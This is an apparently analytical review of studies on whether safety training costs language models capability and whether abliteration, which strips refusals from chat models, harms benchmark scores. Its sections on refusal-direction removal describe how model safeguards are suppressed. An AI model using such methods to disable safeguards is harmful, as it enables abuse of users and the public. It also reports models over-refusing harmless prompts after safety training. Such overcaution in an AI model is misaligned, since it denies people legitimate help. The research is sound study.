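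In a newer experiment, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *Safety Mid-Training*) kept the total amount of data fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 10,000 records, of which they held back 1,000 for validation. One set had no safety examples, one was half safety examples, and one was all safety examples. Each response included a chain of reasoning written either by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 or by the model itself.

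The attack success rate below is the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini, so lower is safer. The general score averages seven tests, including MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and HellaSwag.

| Model and source of the reasoning | Attack success, 0% safety | 50% | 100% | General score, 0% safety | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, Claude | 37.3 | 17.2 | 8.0 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
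| 1.7B, itself | 26.3 | 17.2 | 18.7 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| 4B, Claude | 29.1 | 22.8 | 26.8 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| 4B, itself | 13.6 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 59.4 | 65.6 | 66.2 |
| 8B, Claude | 20.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| 8B, itself | 11.6 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 70.7 | 73.6 | 72.7 |

In all six rows, the model scores higher on the general tests when half its data are safety examples than when none are. Even replacing every general example with a safety example never lowers the score. Zhao and colleagues ran the same comparison on three versions of the models that had already seen safety-related text before fine-tuning. Counting those, 15 pairs of models differ only in whether half the fine-tuning data concerned safety. The half-safety model scores higher in nine, the same in one and lower in five, by at most 1.3 points.

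Most of the differences in the table are small enough that they could come from sampling error, so they don't establish that safety examples improve general capability. Each test used at most 300 questions, which gives a seven-test average around 70 a sampling error of about one point. The safety results are also uneven, since the 4B model trained on Claude's reasoning gave more harmful answers after all-safety training than after the mixed version.

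Fine-tuning on safety alone did no harm, although Aakanksha and colleagues expected it to. The models' low scores before fine-tuning may explain why. The 1.7B base model had a general score of only 29.8 and the 4B model 47.6, and fine-tuning on almost any of the sets raised both far above that. The models are unlikely to have learned that much about the tested subjects from 9,000 examples. More likely, they learned to reason briefly and then state an answer, a format that a well-written refusal with reasoning also teaches. The general examples were mostly everyday instructions and conversations, so the safety examples had little specialist training to displace. In Tülu's mixture, where maths data add eight points to MATH, replacing maths examples with safety examples would have lowered that score.

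The average also omits the two maths tests, GSM8K and MATH-500, because some of the models had trained on data from the same sources. That makes sense for judging those models, but it excludes the subject where the Tülu ablation makes a loss of capability most plausible.

Zhao and colleagues then varied safety data during reinforcement learning, a stage the Tülu ablation did not include. They trained the 1.7B and 4B models on 5,000 prompts, sampling eight answers to each and rewarding those that another model rated higher. In one version, half the prompts tested safety. In the other, all were general and no reward depended on safety. For the ordinary 4B model, replacing the safety prompts with general ones lowered the safety score by 13.2 points and changed the general score little, even though it doubled the number of general prompts.

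### When safety examples dominate

*Safety Mid-Training* mainly proposes teaching safety earlier, in a stage between pretraining and post-training. For each of about 185,000 prompts, the base model writes a short document covering what the user wants, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. It also writes a chain of reasoning that leads to an answer. A larger model filters out poor examples, and the base model trains on the rest, about 200 million tokens.

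| Model | Attack success before | After | General score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 30.4 | 8.4 | 29.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.1 | 6.6 | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.4 | 4.9 | 70.3 | 77.1 |

These gains don't isolate the effect of the safety examples, because 77% of the prompts are ordinary, including thousands of maths problems, and the base models had not yet learned to answer in the expected format.

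Zhao and colleagues ran a better test on the 4B model, changing the share of unsafe prompts while keeping the total number of prompts fixed. With no unsafe prompts, the attack success rate stayed high. When all the prompts were unsafe, it fell to zero, but the model began refusing many harmless requests and its general score dropped. They judged that 25% unsafe prompts gave the best balance of safety, over-refusal and general score, though not necessarily the highest general score.

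This is the clearest sign of lost capability in any of these designs, but it appears only at an extreme that no developer of a general chat model would choose. Some of the drop may also come from refusals rather than lost ability.

How a developer uses the safety examples seems to matter at least as much as whether they are present. When Zhao and colleagues used the reasoning records from their new mid-training stage for ordinary fine-tuning of the 4B model, its general score was 68.9 and its attack success rate was 22.8%. When they used the same records for mid-training, the general score was 74.7 and the attack success rate was 7.5%. The two procedures differ in more than timing. For example, mid-training teaches the model to predict the prompts as well as the responses.

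### Why mixing may cost little

Lambert and colleagues describe their safety data as "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it changes safety and little else. They don't test why. One plausible reason is rehearsal, in which the model keeps training on other skills while it learns when to refuse. More than 88% of the prompts in the full Tülu mixture concern something other than safety, including maths and code. OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT, mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning, worked in much the same way. Rehearsal would also explain why the general score drops when Zhao and colleagues use only unsafe prompts in their large mid-training set. A finished reasoning model usually has less of this protection when researchers add safety training, because its maths training is already over.

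A request for stolen passwords is also easy to tell apart from a geometry problem, so the model can learn to refuse the first without getting worse at solving the second. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are harder to distinguish, and Tülu's safety data include contrasting examples for these cases.

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) study direct preference optimization in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They argue that if the preferred response shares little vocabulary with general training data, learning from it should mostly change different parameters and leave general skills alone. To test this, they sorted preference pairs by similarity to general data and measured forgetting, defined as the average score on general benchmarks before training minus the average after it.

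The results don't support this part of the argument well. Forgetting was 0.95, 1.43, 0.73 and 0.84 points from the least similar group to the fourth, with no clear trend. But the model learned the preferences better in the least similar group, where the gain was 3.80 points, than in the fourth, where it was 2.61. Unfamiliar vocabulary seems to make preferences easier to learn without making forgetting less likely.

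Two other properties predicted forgetting better. The first is how much more likely the model already is to produce one response than the other, measured by average log-probability per token. If the right response is already more likely, further training adds little and may go too far. If the wrong one is much more likely, reversing that takes large changes. Forgetting rose steadily from 0.08 points in the group with the lowest risk by this measure to 0.84 in the fourth.

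The second is the difference in length between the two responses. Direct preference optimization tries to increase a margin, m, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. Kim and colleagues show that it splits into two parts:

m = r̄ · Δℓ + (r₁ − r₂) · ℓ̄

Here r₁ is the average change in log-probability per token of the preferred response since training began, r₂ is the same for the rejected response, and r̄ is the mean of the two. Δℓ is the preferred response's length minus the rejected one's, and ℓ̄ is their average length. The first part depends on length, while the second reflects a real change in preference.

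Safety data could easily run into this problem. For example, the preferred response might be a 40-token refusal and the rejected one a 400-token harmful answer. If training lowers the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01, then r₁ and r₂ are equal and the second part is zero. But Δℓ is −360, so the first part is +3.6 and the margin grows, even though the model has not learned to prefer the refusal. It has only become less likely to produce either text, which could affect unrelated skills. In the experiment, which used human preference data and not this made-up pair, forgetting rose from 0.38 points in the group with the lowest length risk to 1.77 in the third group, then fell to 1.35 in the fourth.

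Tülu 3 avoids much of this because Lambert and colleagues used a version of the method that divides each response's log-probability by its length. That removes the first part of the formula, leaving only the difference between r₁ and r₂. In their trials on general preference data, an early fine-tuned model averaged 55.7 before preference training and 55.2 after training with the ordinary method. With the length-normalised version, it averaged 57.3 under the best settings and 46.8 under the worst.

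All of these trials used the same data, yet their results span more than ten points. Removing all the safety examples from fine-tuning made a difference of 0.6 points. If scores fall after safety training, a developer therefore has good reason to check the method and settings before blaming the safety content. However, none of these trials isolates examples about harm, so it is still unclear whether safety preferences cause more forgetting than other preferences.

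### From public recipes to commercial models

The matched comparisons cover models of up to 8 billion parameters with fairly short post-training. Commercial developers train much larger models, usually on undisclosed data. Lambert and colleagues noted that in November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had publicly available post-training data. Without that data, outsiders can't repeat the training with the safety examples removed.

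Safety training in a commercial recipe might reduce capability more or less than it does in Tülu's. The recipe might use a larger share of refusals, or apply safety rewards throughout long reinforcement learning. It might also include better contrasting examples, which would reduce the loss. One mixture with 12% safety prompts did little harm to an 8-billion-parameter model, but we can't tell from that result which of these applies elsewhere. Ordinary maths, programming and general knowledge questions also give a model few reasons to refuse, so tests made up of them could miss a loss limited to virology or computer security.

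Larger models are also harder to compare, even when the data are public. Tülu's three 70-billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop at the usual 5% significance level would take roughly 28 runs with safety data and 28 without. Each run used 64 GPUs for 50 hours, so supervised fine-tuning alone would take about 180,000 GPU-hours.

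## Safety training added to reasoning models

Tülu 3 lost almost no capability when Lambert and colleagues mixed safety examples into the rest of its fine-tuning data. Finished reasoning models lose much more when researchers train them further on safety examples alone.

Researchers add safety training to reasoning models because reasoning training seems to weaken refusals. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its open-weight reasoning model, rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was developed from.

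### The Safety Tax experiment

The *Safety Tax* team, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, simplified the development of a reasoning model to two steps, reasoning training followed by safety training. For the first step, they downloaded three finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, s1.1-32B, LIMO and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which the paper describes as descendants of the same Qwen chat model. For the second, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 safety examples for five passes, with no maths or other general material mixed in.

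They ran this with two datasets:

- In DirectRefusal, which the team built from an existing collection of refusals, every example has the same one-sentence chain of reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.
- SafeChain is a larger dataset by other researchers, from which the team took 1,000 harmful requests. Its reasoning runs to several paragraphs that consider what the user might want and why helping would be wrong. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model wrote it.

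The accuracy tests were GPQA, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and MATH-500 (500 problems). To test safety, the team gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts and used a moderation model to classify the answers. The moderation model applied a broad standard of harm, flagging even an answer that translates an English swear word into Spanish.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
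|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal cut harmful answers by 59.6 points and average accuracy by 30.9, while SafeChain cut harmful answers by 29.6 points and average accuracy by 7.1. After DirectRefusal, the model did worse on all three tests than the chat model had done before it learned to reason, so DirectRefusal did more than undo the reasoning training. Accuracy also fell by 43 points on a set of 500 maths problems, which is far too much to be sampling error. SafeChain's effect on accuracy is less certain because its ten-point drop on AIME is only three problems, but accuracy fell on all three tests.

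The team repeated the comparison on the other two models, using only GPQA for accuracy.

| Reasoning model | GPQA: before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers: before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled 32B | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO 32B | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

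From these results, *Safety Tax* concludes that the trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, even with that condition. LIMO lost eight points of accuracy after training on SafeChain and became no safer, so it didn't trade accuracy for safety. The DeepSeek model lost one point of accuracy, or two questions, while its rate of harmful answers fell by 8.6 points. The loss of accuracy depends on the combination of model and data, and testing two datasets can't show that no better combination exists.

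The two-step procedure is also harsher than DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek's late reinforcement learning stage was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while refining its reasoning, according to the passage of the company's report that the team quotes. The team used supervised fine-tuning on safety data alone, and they acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning. They also didn't train a comparison model on 1,000 equally short harmless answers.

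### Short reasoning and borrowed style

One proposed explanation for the loss is that a model trained on very short reasoning may learn to stop reasoning early on maths problems too. Over five passes through DirectRefusal, it practises the same one-line chain of reasoning 5,000 times. The evidence is that DirectRefusal lowered all three models' accuracy more than SafeChain did. But the two datasets differ in much more than length, and the team doesn't report how long the models reasoned on the maths problems, which would be the most direct check.

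The other proposed cause is that training on safety answers written by a different model changes how the trained model writes, which harms its reasoning. The team suggested this after noticing that SafeChain, which a DeepSeek model wrote, did little damage to the DeepSeek model and several times as much to the other two.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. (Huang also led the original study.) Before safety training, they had the model to be trained, s1.1-7B, rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or discussed the rewriting task, they used the original text instead. They then trained the model on either the original or the rewritten examples, with the same settings.

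The safety training used three datasets: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length and cites safety policies. R1-ACT has 959 examples in which the model restates the request, judges whether it is harmful and then either stops or helps. The reasoning score is the average of scores on GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The safety score is the average share of safe answers on three sets of harmful prompts. Before safety training, the model scored 57.8 for reasoning and 38.3 for safety.

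| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered 30 points of reasoning performance and lowered safety by about three points. This is strong evidence that reasoning and safety don't trade off at a fixed rate. However, the rewritten versions still left the model 9 to 16 points below its original reasoning score. s1.1-32B showed the same partial recovery. Its score fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original DirectRefusal and to 60.1 with the rewritten one.

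These results are also evidence against brevity as the main cause. In the rewritten DirectRefusal example that Xie and colleagues print, the reasoning is still a single sentence: "For safety, I must not answer this question." If short reasoning were the main cause, the rewritten example should do about as much damage as the original. STAR-1's reasoning is typically four to eight paragraphs long, and the model still lost 17 points. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study that the paper cites, found that shorter safety reasoning can give a better balance.

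The case for style is better, but having a model rewrite the examples probably also makes their wording more varied. DirectRefusal uses one fixed sentence throughout, and R1-ACT's harmful examples all end their reasoning with a fixed statement. These two datasets gained 30 and 21 points from rewriting, while STAR-1, whose reasoning already varied between requests, gained three. Harm from training on a repeated phrase would explain this pattern at least as well as harm from a foreign style. Separating the two explanations would require training the model on rewrites by a different model, which would be varied but still foreign in style.

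As further evidence, Xie and colleagues show that accuracy falls as the model's answers to MATH-500 drift away from the original model's answers. Accuracy was 56.6% with 100 unrewritten DirectRefusal examples and 16.4% with 600. In a second series, they kept 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from none to all. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the answers moved closer to the original model's. But a model that starts getting maths problems wrong will usually write different answers, so the drift could be a result of the lost accuracy and not its cause.

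The two series also appear to include the same condition, 600 unrewritten examples, but accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. The paper doesn't explain the gap. If it reflects ordinary variation between training runs, STAR-1's three-point gain from rewriting is very little evidence that rewriting helps.

### Lost ability or refused problems

Part of the loss may come from needless refusals rather than weaker reasoning. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B refused about half of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from none before. Xie and colleagues found that the model relied on stock phrases from the safety data, and they say this explains why its answers on MATH-500 shared so few words with the original model's. If they are right, the model was refusing some ordinary maths problems.

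This would mean that part of the fall on MATH-500 from 81.4 to 10.2 came from refusals rather than lost ability. Neither *Safety Tax* nor the rewriting study reports how many maths and science questions the models refused, so readers can't separate the two effects. Counting stock refusals in the saved answers would be enough to do so.

Another weakness of the rewriting study's scores is that models had only 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer combined, which is tight for a model that reasons at length. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4 of the Qwen chat model listed for comparison, and running out of tokens is a likely reason. Anything that changes how long a model reasons could therefore change its score without changing its ability to solve the problems.

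The tax disappeared in one run, in which Xie and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters (a low-rank method) on the rewritten DirectRefusal data instead of updating every parameter. The model scored 59.2 on reasoning, against 57.8 before training, and 98.7 on safety, meaning it answered nearly every harmful prompt safely. We can't tell from the comparison run on the original text whether the rewriting was responsible, because that model seems to have learned nothing: its scores on all three safety tests are identical to those of the untrained model. Still, if the result holds up in a repeat, it is a counterexample to the claim that the tax is unavoidable.

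### RealSafe-R1

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, had already reported almost no loss of capability a month after the original study. They gave DeepSeek-R1 harmful requests, instructed it to refuse clearly whenever it found an obvious risk while reasoning, and discarded any response that didn't refuse. They then fine-tuned five sizes of DeepSeek's distilled models on the remaining 15,000 examples. DeepSeek had trained those models on DeepSeek-R1's writing, so the safety examples were in a familiar style.

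The published average of five tests fell by 0.1 points for the smallest model and rose for the other four models. However, one of the tests is TruthfulQA, where a model scores by avoiding false statements and so can gain by becoming more cautious. TruthfulQA scores rose by 3 to 8 points at every model size. The table shows the average change with and without TruthfulQA, and the change on LiveCodeBench, the programming test.

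| Model size | Published average | Without TruthfulQA | LiveCodeBench | Harmless XSTest prompts answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −0.1 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 78.4% → 18.4% |
| 7B | +0.2 | −1.0 | −3.6 | 90.0% → 9.6% |
| 8B | +1.0 | −0.8 | −3.0 | 90.8% → 56.8% |
| 14B | +2.4 | +1.2 | −1.8 | 94.0% → 74.8% |
| 32B | +0.7 | −1.1 | −0.6 | 94.0% → 79.2% |

On maths, science and programming alone, four of the five models lost a little, usually about one point. Programming scores fell at all five sizes. If rises and falls were equally likely, all five scores would fall about once in 32 tries, but programming was the worst of four tests, and the chance of seeing this in at least one of four is higher. The safety gains were large. On a set of harmful prompts scored from 0 to 1 for compliance, the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.25 to 0.00, and from 0.73 to 0.27 when an automated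 attacker kept rewording the request.

So safety training reduces capability only slightly here, and possibly not at all for some model sizes. The data's familiar style could explain this, but so could the gentler training. Zhang and colleagues went through their data once, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) one-tenth of the one in *Safety Tax*. Nobody has trained these models on DirectRefusal at the lower rate, or on the RealSafe data at the higher one, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributes.

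The paper also compares its 8-billion-parameter RealSafe model with one that SafeChain's developers trained from the same DeepSeek model. The SafeChain version scored 2.7 points below the original on the four reasoning tests, with most of the gap on AIME, and its compliance with harmful prompts fell only from 0.36 to 0.19. The RealSafe version lost 0.8 points, and its compliance fell to 0.00. The safer model therefore scored slightly higher on reasoning, the opposite of what we would expect under a strict trade-off between safety and reasoning.

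RealSafe does make models refuse more harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues call the increase slight, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the 7-billion-parameter model fully answered fell from 90% to under 10%. They suspect the cause is the absence of harmless examples in the training data. The same model's score on MATH-500 rose by 1.2 points, so a model can become much more likely to refuse anything that sounds dangerous and still answer maths problems normally.

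### SAVeR² and mixed training

*SAVeR²* mixes safety training with general training, an approach that seems to have protected Tülu 3, but does so late in training. After a short warm-up on 100 safety examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful requests, maths, programming and general questions. Another model grades its responses to harmful requests on whether it recognises the risk in its reasoning, whether anything harmful appears, whether its answer matches its reasoning, and whether its refusals include something useful.

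The method also tries to stop safety updates from undoing reasoning. At each step, the training program calculates one direction of change that would improve safety, s, and one that would improve reasoning, r. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part of s:

s′ = s − [min(0, s·r) / ‖r‖²] × r

The product s·r is negative when s and r partly oppose each other. Suppose the model had only two parameters, with r = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 2). Then s·r is −1 and the corrected safety direction is (0, 2), which keeps the safety change to the second parameter and removes the change to the first that opposed r.

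The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the corrected safety update can't lower the reasoning objective. The remaining error grows with the square of the step size. This guarantee is narrower than the claim to eliminate the safety tax, because it covers only the reasoning examples in the current batch, not every skill a benchmark might test. The program also keeps only the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, so that less of the safety signal is lost. The examples that a safety update would harm most are therefore the least likely to be protected.

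*SAVeR²* counts a fall in the reasoning score as tax and a rise as zero, so random error pushes the measured tax up on average. If the true change were zero and the measured change varied around it with a standard deviation of two points, the average tax would be about 0.8 points.

The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU for DeepSeek's distilled models. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, used here with a single reward for safe answers.

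| Model size | Before | After SAVeR² | After GRPO | After fine-tuning on STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| 7B | 65.5 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 61.5 |
| 14B | 73.3 | 73.8 | 72.5 | 68.7 |

By the paper's definition, the tax on the average score is zero at two model sizes and 0.7 points at the third. Averaging obscures a 6.0-point drop on LiveCodeBench for the 7-billion-parameter model, which gained slightly on three of the other tests and stayed level on AIME. The same model lost 0.2 points on GDPval and 0.4 on ProfBench, two tests of professional work. The team also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but reported only one general capability score for it, MMLU, which fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

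Among the comparison methods, plain GRPO, with no reward for reasoning, lowered scores by between one and four points, far less than the 31 points s1.1-32B lost with DirectRefusal. Training on STAR-1, another comparison method, lowered the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score by four points, whereas s1.1-7B lost 17 points with it in the rewriting study. DeepSeek-R1 generated STAR-1's responses, so this again fits the idea that training on a familiar style does less harm, although the two studies used different tests.

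Most of the preserved reasoning ability probably doesn't depend on the mathematical correction. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 90.6 on MATH-500 and 32.5 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 93.1 and 33.7 for the full method. Without the reasoning data, it scores 90.6 and 30.1. Both reduced versions stay within about two points of the original model's 92.8 on MATH-500, but neither they nor the full method matches its 39.8 on LiveCodeBench.

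It is also unclear whether any one model has all the advertised qualities. The team trained one version with extra harmless examples, which wrongly refused 22% of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, and one without them, which refused 48%. The safety scores published next to the capability results match those of the version that refused 48%. The paper gives no separate maths or programming scores for the version that refused 22%.

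### How small a tax these studies could detect

None of the four studies reports repeating a training run to see how much the result changes, and none puts error bars on its scores. Zhang and colleagues averaged several answers per question, which reduces the randomness in scores that comes from the answers but not from the training. The checklist at the end of *SAVeR²* states that the paper reports error bars, but the results tables have none.

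Two of the teams tested DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model before safety training, and their results give a rough idea of the uncertainty. The model scored 34.3 on LiveCodeBench in the RealSafe tests and 39.8 in the SAVeR² tests, although both papers describe the same number of problems from the same months. That difference, about nine problems out of 166, is nearly as large as the drop after SAVeR² training. DirectRefusal's losses are far larger than this difference, but RealSafe's losses of about a point and SAVeR²'s small gains are well within it. The results therefore rule out a large loss of capability from the gentler methods, but not a loss of one or two points.

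## General benchmark scores after refusals are removed

The studies in the previous section added safety training to finished models. Other researchers have suppressed refusals in released chat models. In many chat models, refusing depends largely on a small part of the internal activity, which someone with access to the parameters can suppress while leaving most other behaviour unchanged. General test scores usually change little, though some change a lot.

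### Thirteen chat models in 2024

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed refusals from 13 chat models in the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran the same six tests on each model before and after the change. The averages and counts below are calculated from the published scores.

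| Test | Average change | Largest fall | Largest rise | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.5 | −2.0 | +0.2 | 9 of 13 |
| ARC (science questions) | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.7 | 9 of 13 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | −0.8 | −6.3 | +1.5 | 10 of 13 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | −0.3 | −1.3 | +0.7 | 8 of 13 |
| TinyHellaSwag (400 questions from HellaSwag) | 0.0 | −2.5 | +3.2 | 7 of 13 |
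| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −3.2 | −5.9 | none | 13 of 13 |

Excluding TruthfulQA, 11 of the 13 models stayed within the 99% confidence interval of their original score on every test. The exceptions were Qwen 7B, which fell by 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 points on GSM8K (from 48.1 to 41.8), and Yi 34B, which fell by just over one point on each of MMLU and WinoGrande.

A model can get slightly worse even if its score stays within the confidence interval, so the results are more informative together. In 65 before-and-after comparisons on the five tests other than TruthfulQA, scores fell in 43 and rose in 20, with an average change of −0.4 points. Results from several tests of one model aren't independent, but the imbalance suggests that the alteration lowered these models' scores, probably by less than half a point.

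### Why TruthfulQA falls

TruthfulQA's questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that chat models are trained to handle carefully. Arditi and colleagues give one example, a question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise. The altered copy agreed that there was no definitive proof, then listed reasons why a government might hide the truth. Both answers included the relevant fact, but the altered copy went along with the question more.

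Results from the other designs fit this explanation. Tülu 3 scored 1.3 points higher on TruthfulQA with safety data than without, and the RealSafe models gained 3 to 8 points from extra safety training. Safety training seems to teach a habit that raises TruthfulQA scores, so a lower score after refusals are removed is weak evidence of lost knowledge.

The loss of refusals probably explains little of the fall in TruthfulQA scores. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced the test, defines an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. "No comment" therefore counts as truthful, and a model could lose points by attempting questions it used to decline. But chat models decline few of them. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted 129 refusals from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 184 from a 70-billion-parameter one in a set of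 14,000 TruthfulQA prompts, or about 1%. The public leaderboard whose settings Arditi and colleagues followed also ran the test as multiple choice, so a model could not refuse.

Removing refusals can change a model's behavior even on a task it never refuses. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked two open-weight models and copies of them with refusals removed to predict whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in the following week. The predictions covered 18 weeks, and none of the models refused. The altered Gemma 4 predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen3 7.4 points more often. Both altered copies also used fewer words that express uncertainty when they had to argue against their own predictions.

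None of the four models showed any skill at predicting share prices, so an accuracy score would have missed the change. The work is a draft by one independent researcher, Fafuła, who chose the list of uncertainty words only after the run. The shift towards optimism is stronger evidence because Fafuła had registered that prediction in advance. If altered models are also less likely to express doubt about a false premise, that would lower their TruthfulQA scores, but nobody has tested the connection directly.

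### Damage that an average hides

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried to remove refusals from 16 chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Only three of them have benchmark scores from before and after. The table gives the change in points under three methods, here called A, B and C.

| Model and method | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
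| DeepSeek 7B, A | −0.5 | −4.5 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B, B | −0.4 | −1.0 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B, C | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Mistral 7B, A | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mistral 7B, B | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Mistral 7B, C | −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B, A | −1.6 | −18.8 | −1.5 | −7.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B, B | −0.7 | +1.5 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Yi 1.5 9B, C | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

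After method A, Yi solved 52.1% of the school maths problems, down from 70.9%, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points. Multiple-choice tests alone would have made the damage look slight. Averaging across models also hides the problem, since the mean of all 27 changes is −1.2 points, but eight of the nine altered models lost less than two points on average and the ninth lost more than seven.

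Maths may be more fragile because one mistake can spoil a whole solution. If a problem needs five correct steps and the chance of getting each one right falls from 93% to 88%, the share of problems solved falls from about 70% to 53%. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to rate the right option above the others, and a small disturbance often leaves that ranking unchanged.

Young suggests another explanation, that refusal and mathematical reasoning share some internal mechanisms. Methods B and C left Yi's maths performance intact, which counts against this explanation if they removed refusals as thoroughly as method A did. We can't tell whether they did, because the study's main results give refusal rates only for method A. Without those rates, it is also hard to conclude that B and C are gentler, since a method can preserve every score by changing the model very little.

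Each altered model also comes from a single run. The standard error on GSM8K is about 1.3 points, so Yi's 1.5-point rise under method B could easily be chance. DeepSeek's 4.5-point fall is only slightly too large to be chance, and the 18.8-point fall is far too large.

Larger and newer models show a similar pattern. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, made 42 altered copies of ten chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and tested them on knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. Average scores across the five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, and Young treats differences of one or two points on a single test as noise. But one copy of OLMo 2 32B lost 13.2 points on a programming test, which by itself would lower a five-test average by only 2.6 points.

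The worst damage was to an altered Gemma 4 31B, which Young tested as a control and did not count among the 42 variants. It lost 53.0 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 9.7 on MMLU-Pro, and its average fell by 21.4 points. Judging by the published figures, its score on the reasoning test changed by less than a point. Yi's losses were mostly in maths and Gemma's were mostly in programming, so a good score in one of these areas doesn't show that the other is intact.

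A stable score also means little unless the model has actually stopped refusing. In the same study, another altered copy of Gemma 4 31B still refused 90% of harmful prompts, about as many as the original. Its capability results therefore can't show how removing refusals affects performance.

### Copies made by other people

Most people who use a refusal-removed model download one that somebody else made, and their main source of information about it is the model card, a description published by the uploader. Test scores on a card are claims by an interested party, as are those on the website of a company that sells access to such models, though they may still be accurate. Young tested eight public copies made by other people. Four of them refused less than Young's own best copy of the same model, and the average capability of those four stayed within a point of the originals'.

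One model card reported no refusals in 100 prompts, but when Young altered the same model with the same default settings, 59 refusals remained in one run and 63 in another. Young didn't repeat the uploader's exact run, so this doesn't prove the claim false, but it shows that users can't count on the advertised result. Researchers also have a stake in their findings, since Arditi and colleagues were evaluating their own method and Young publishes altered models.

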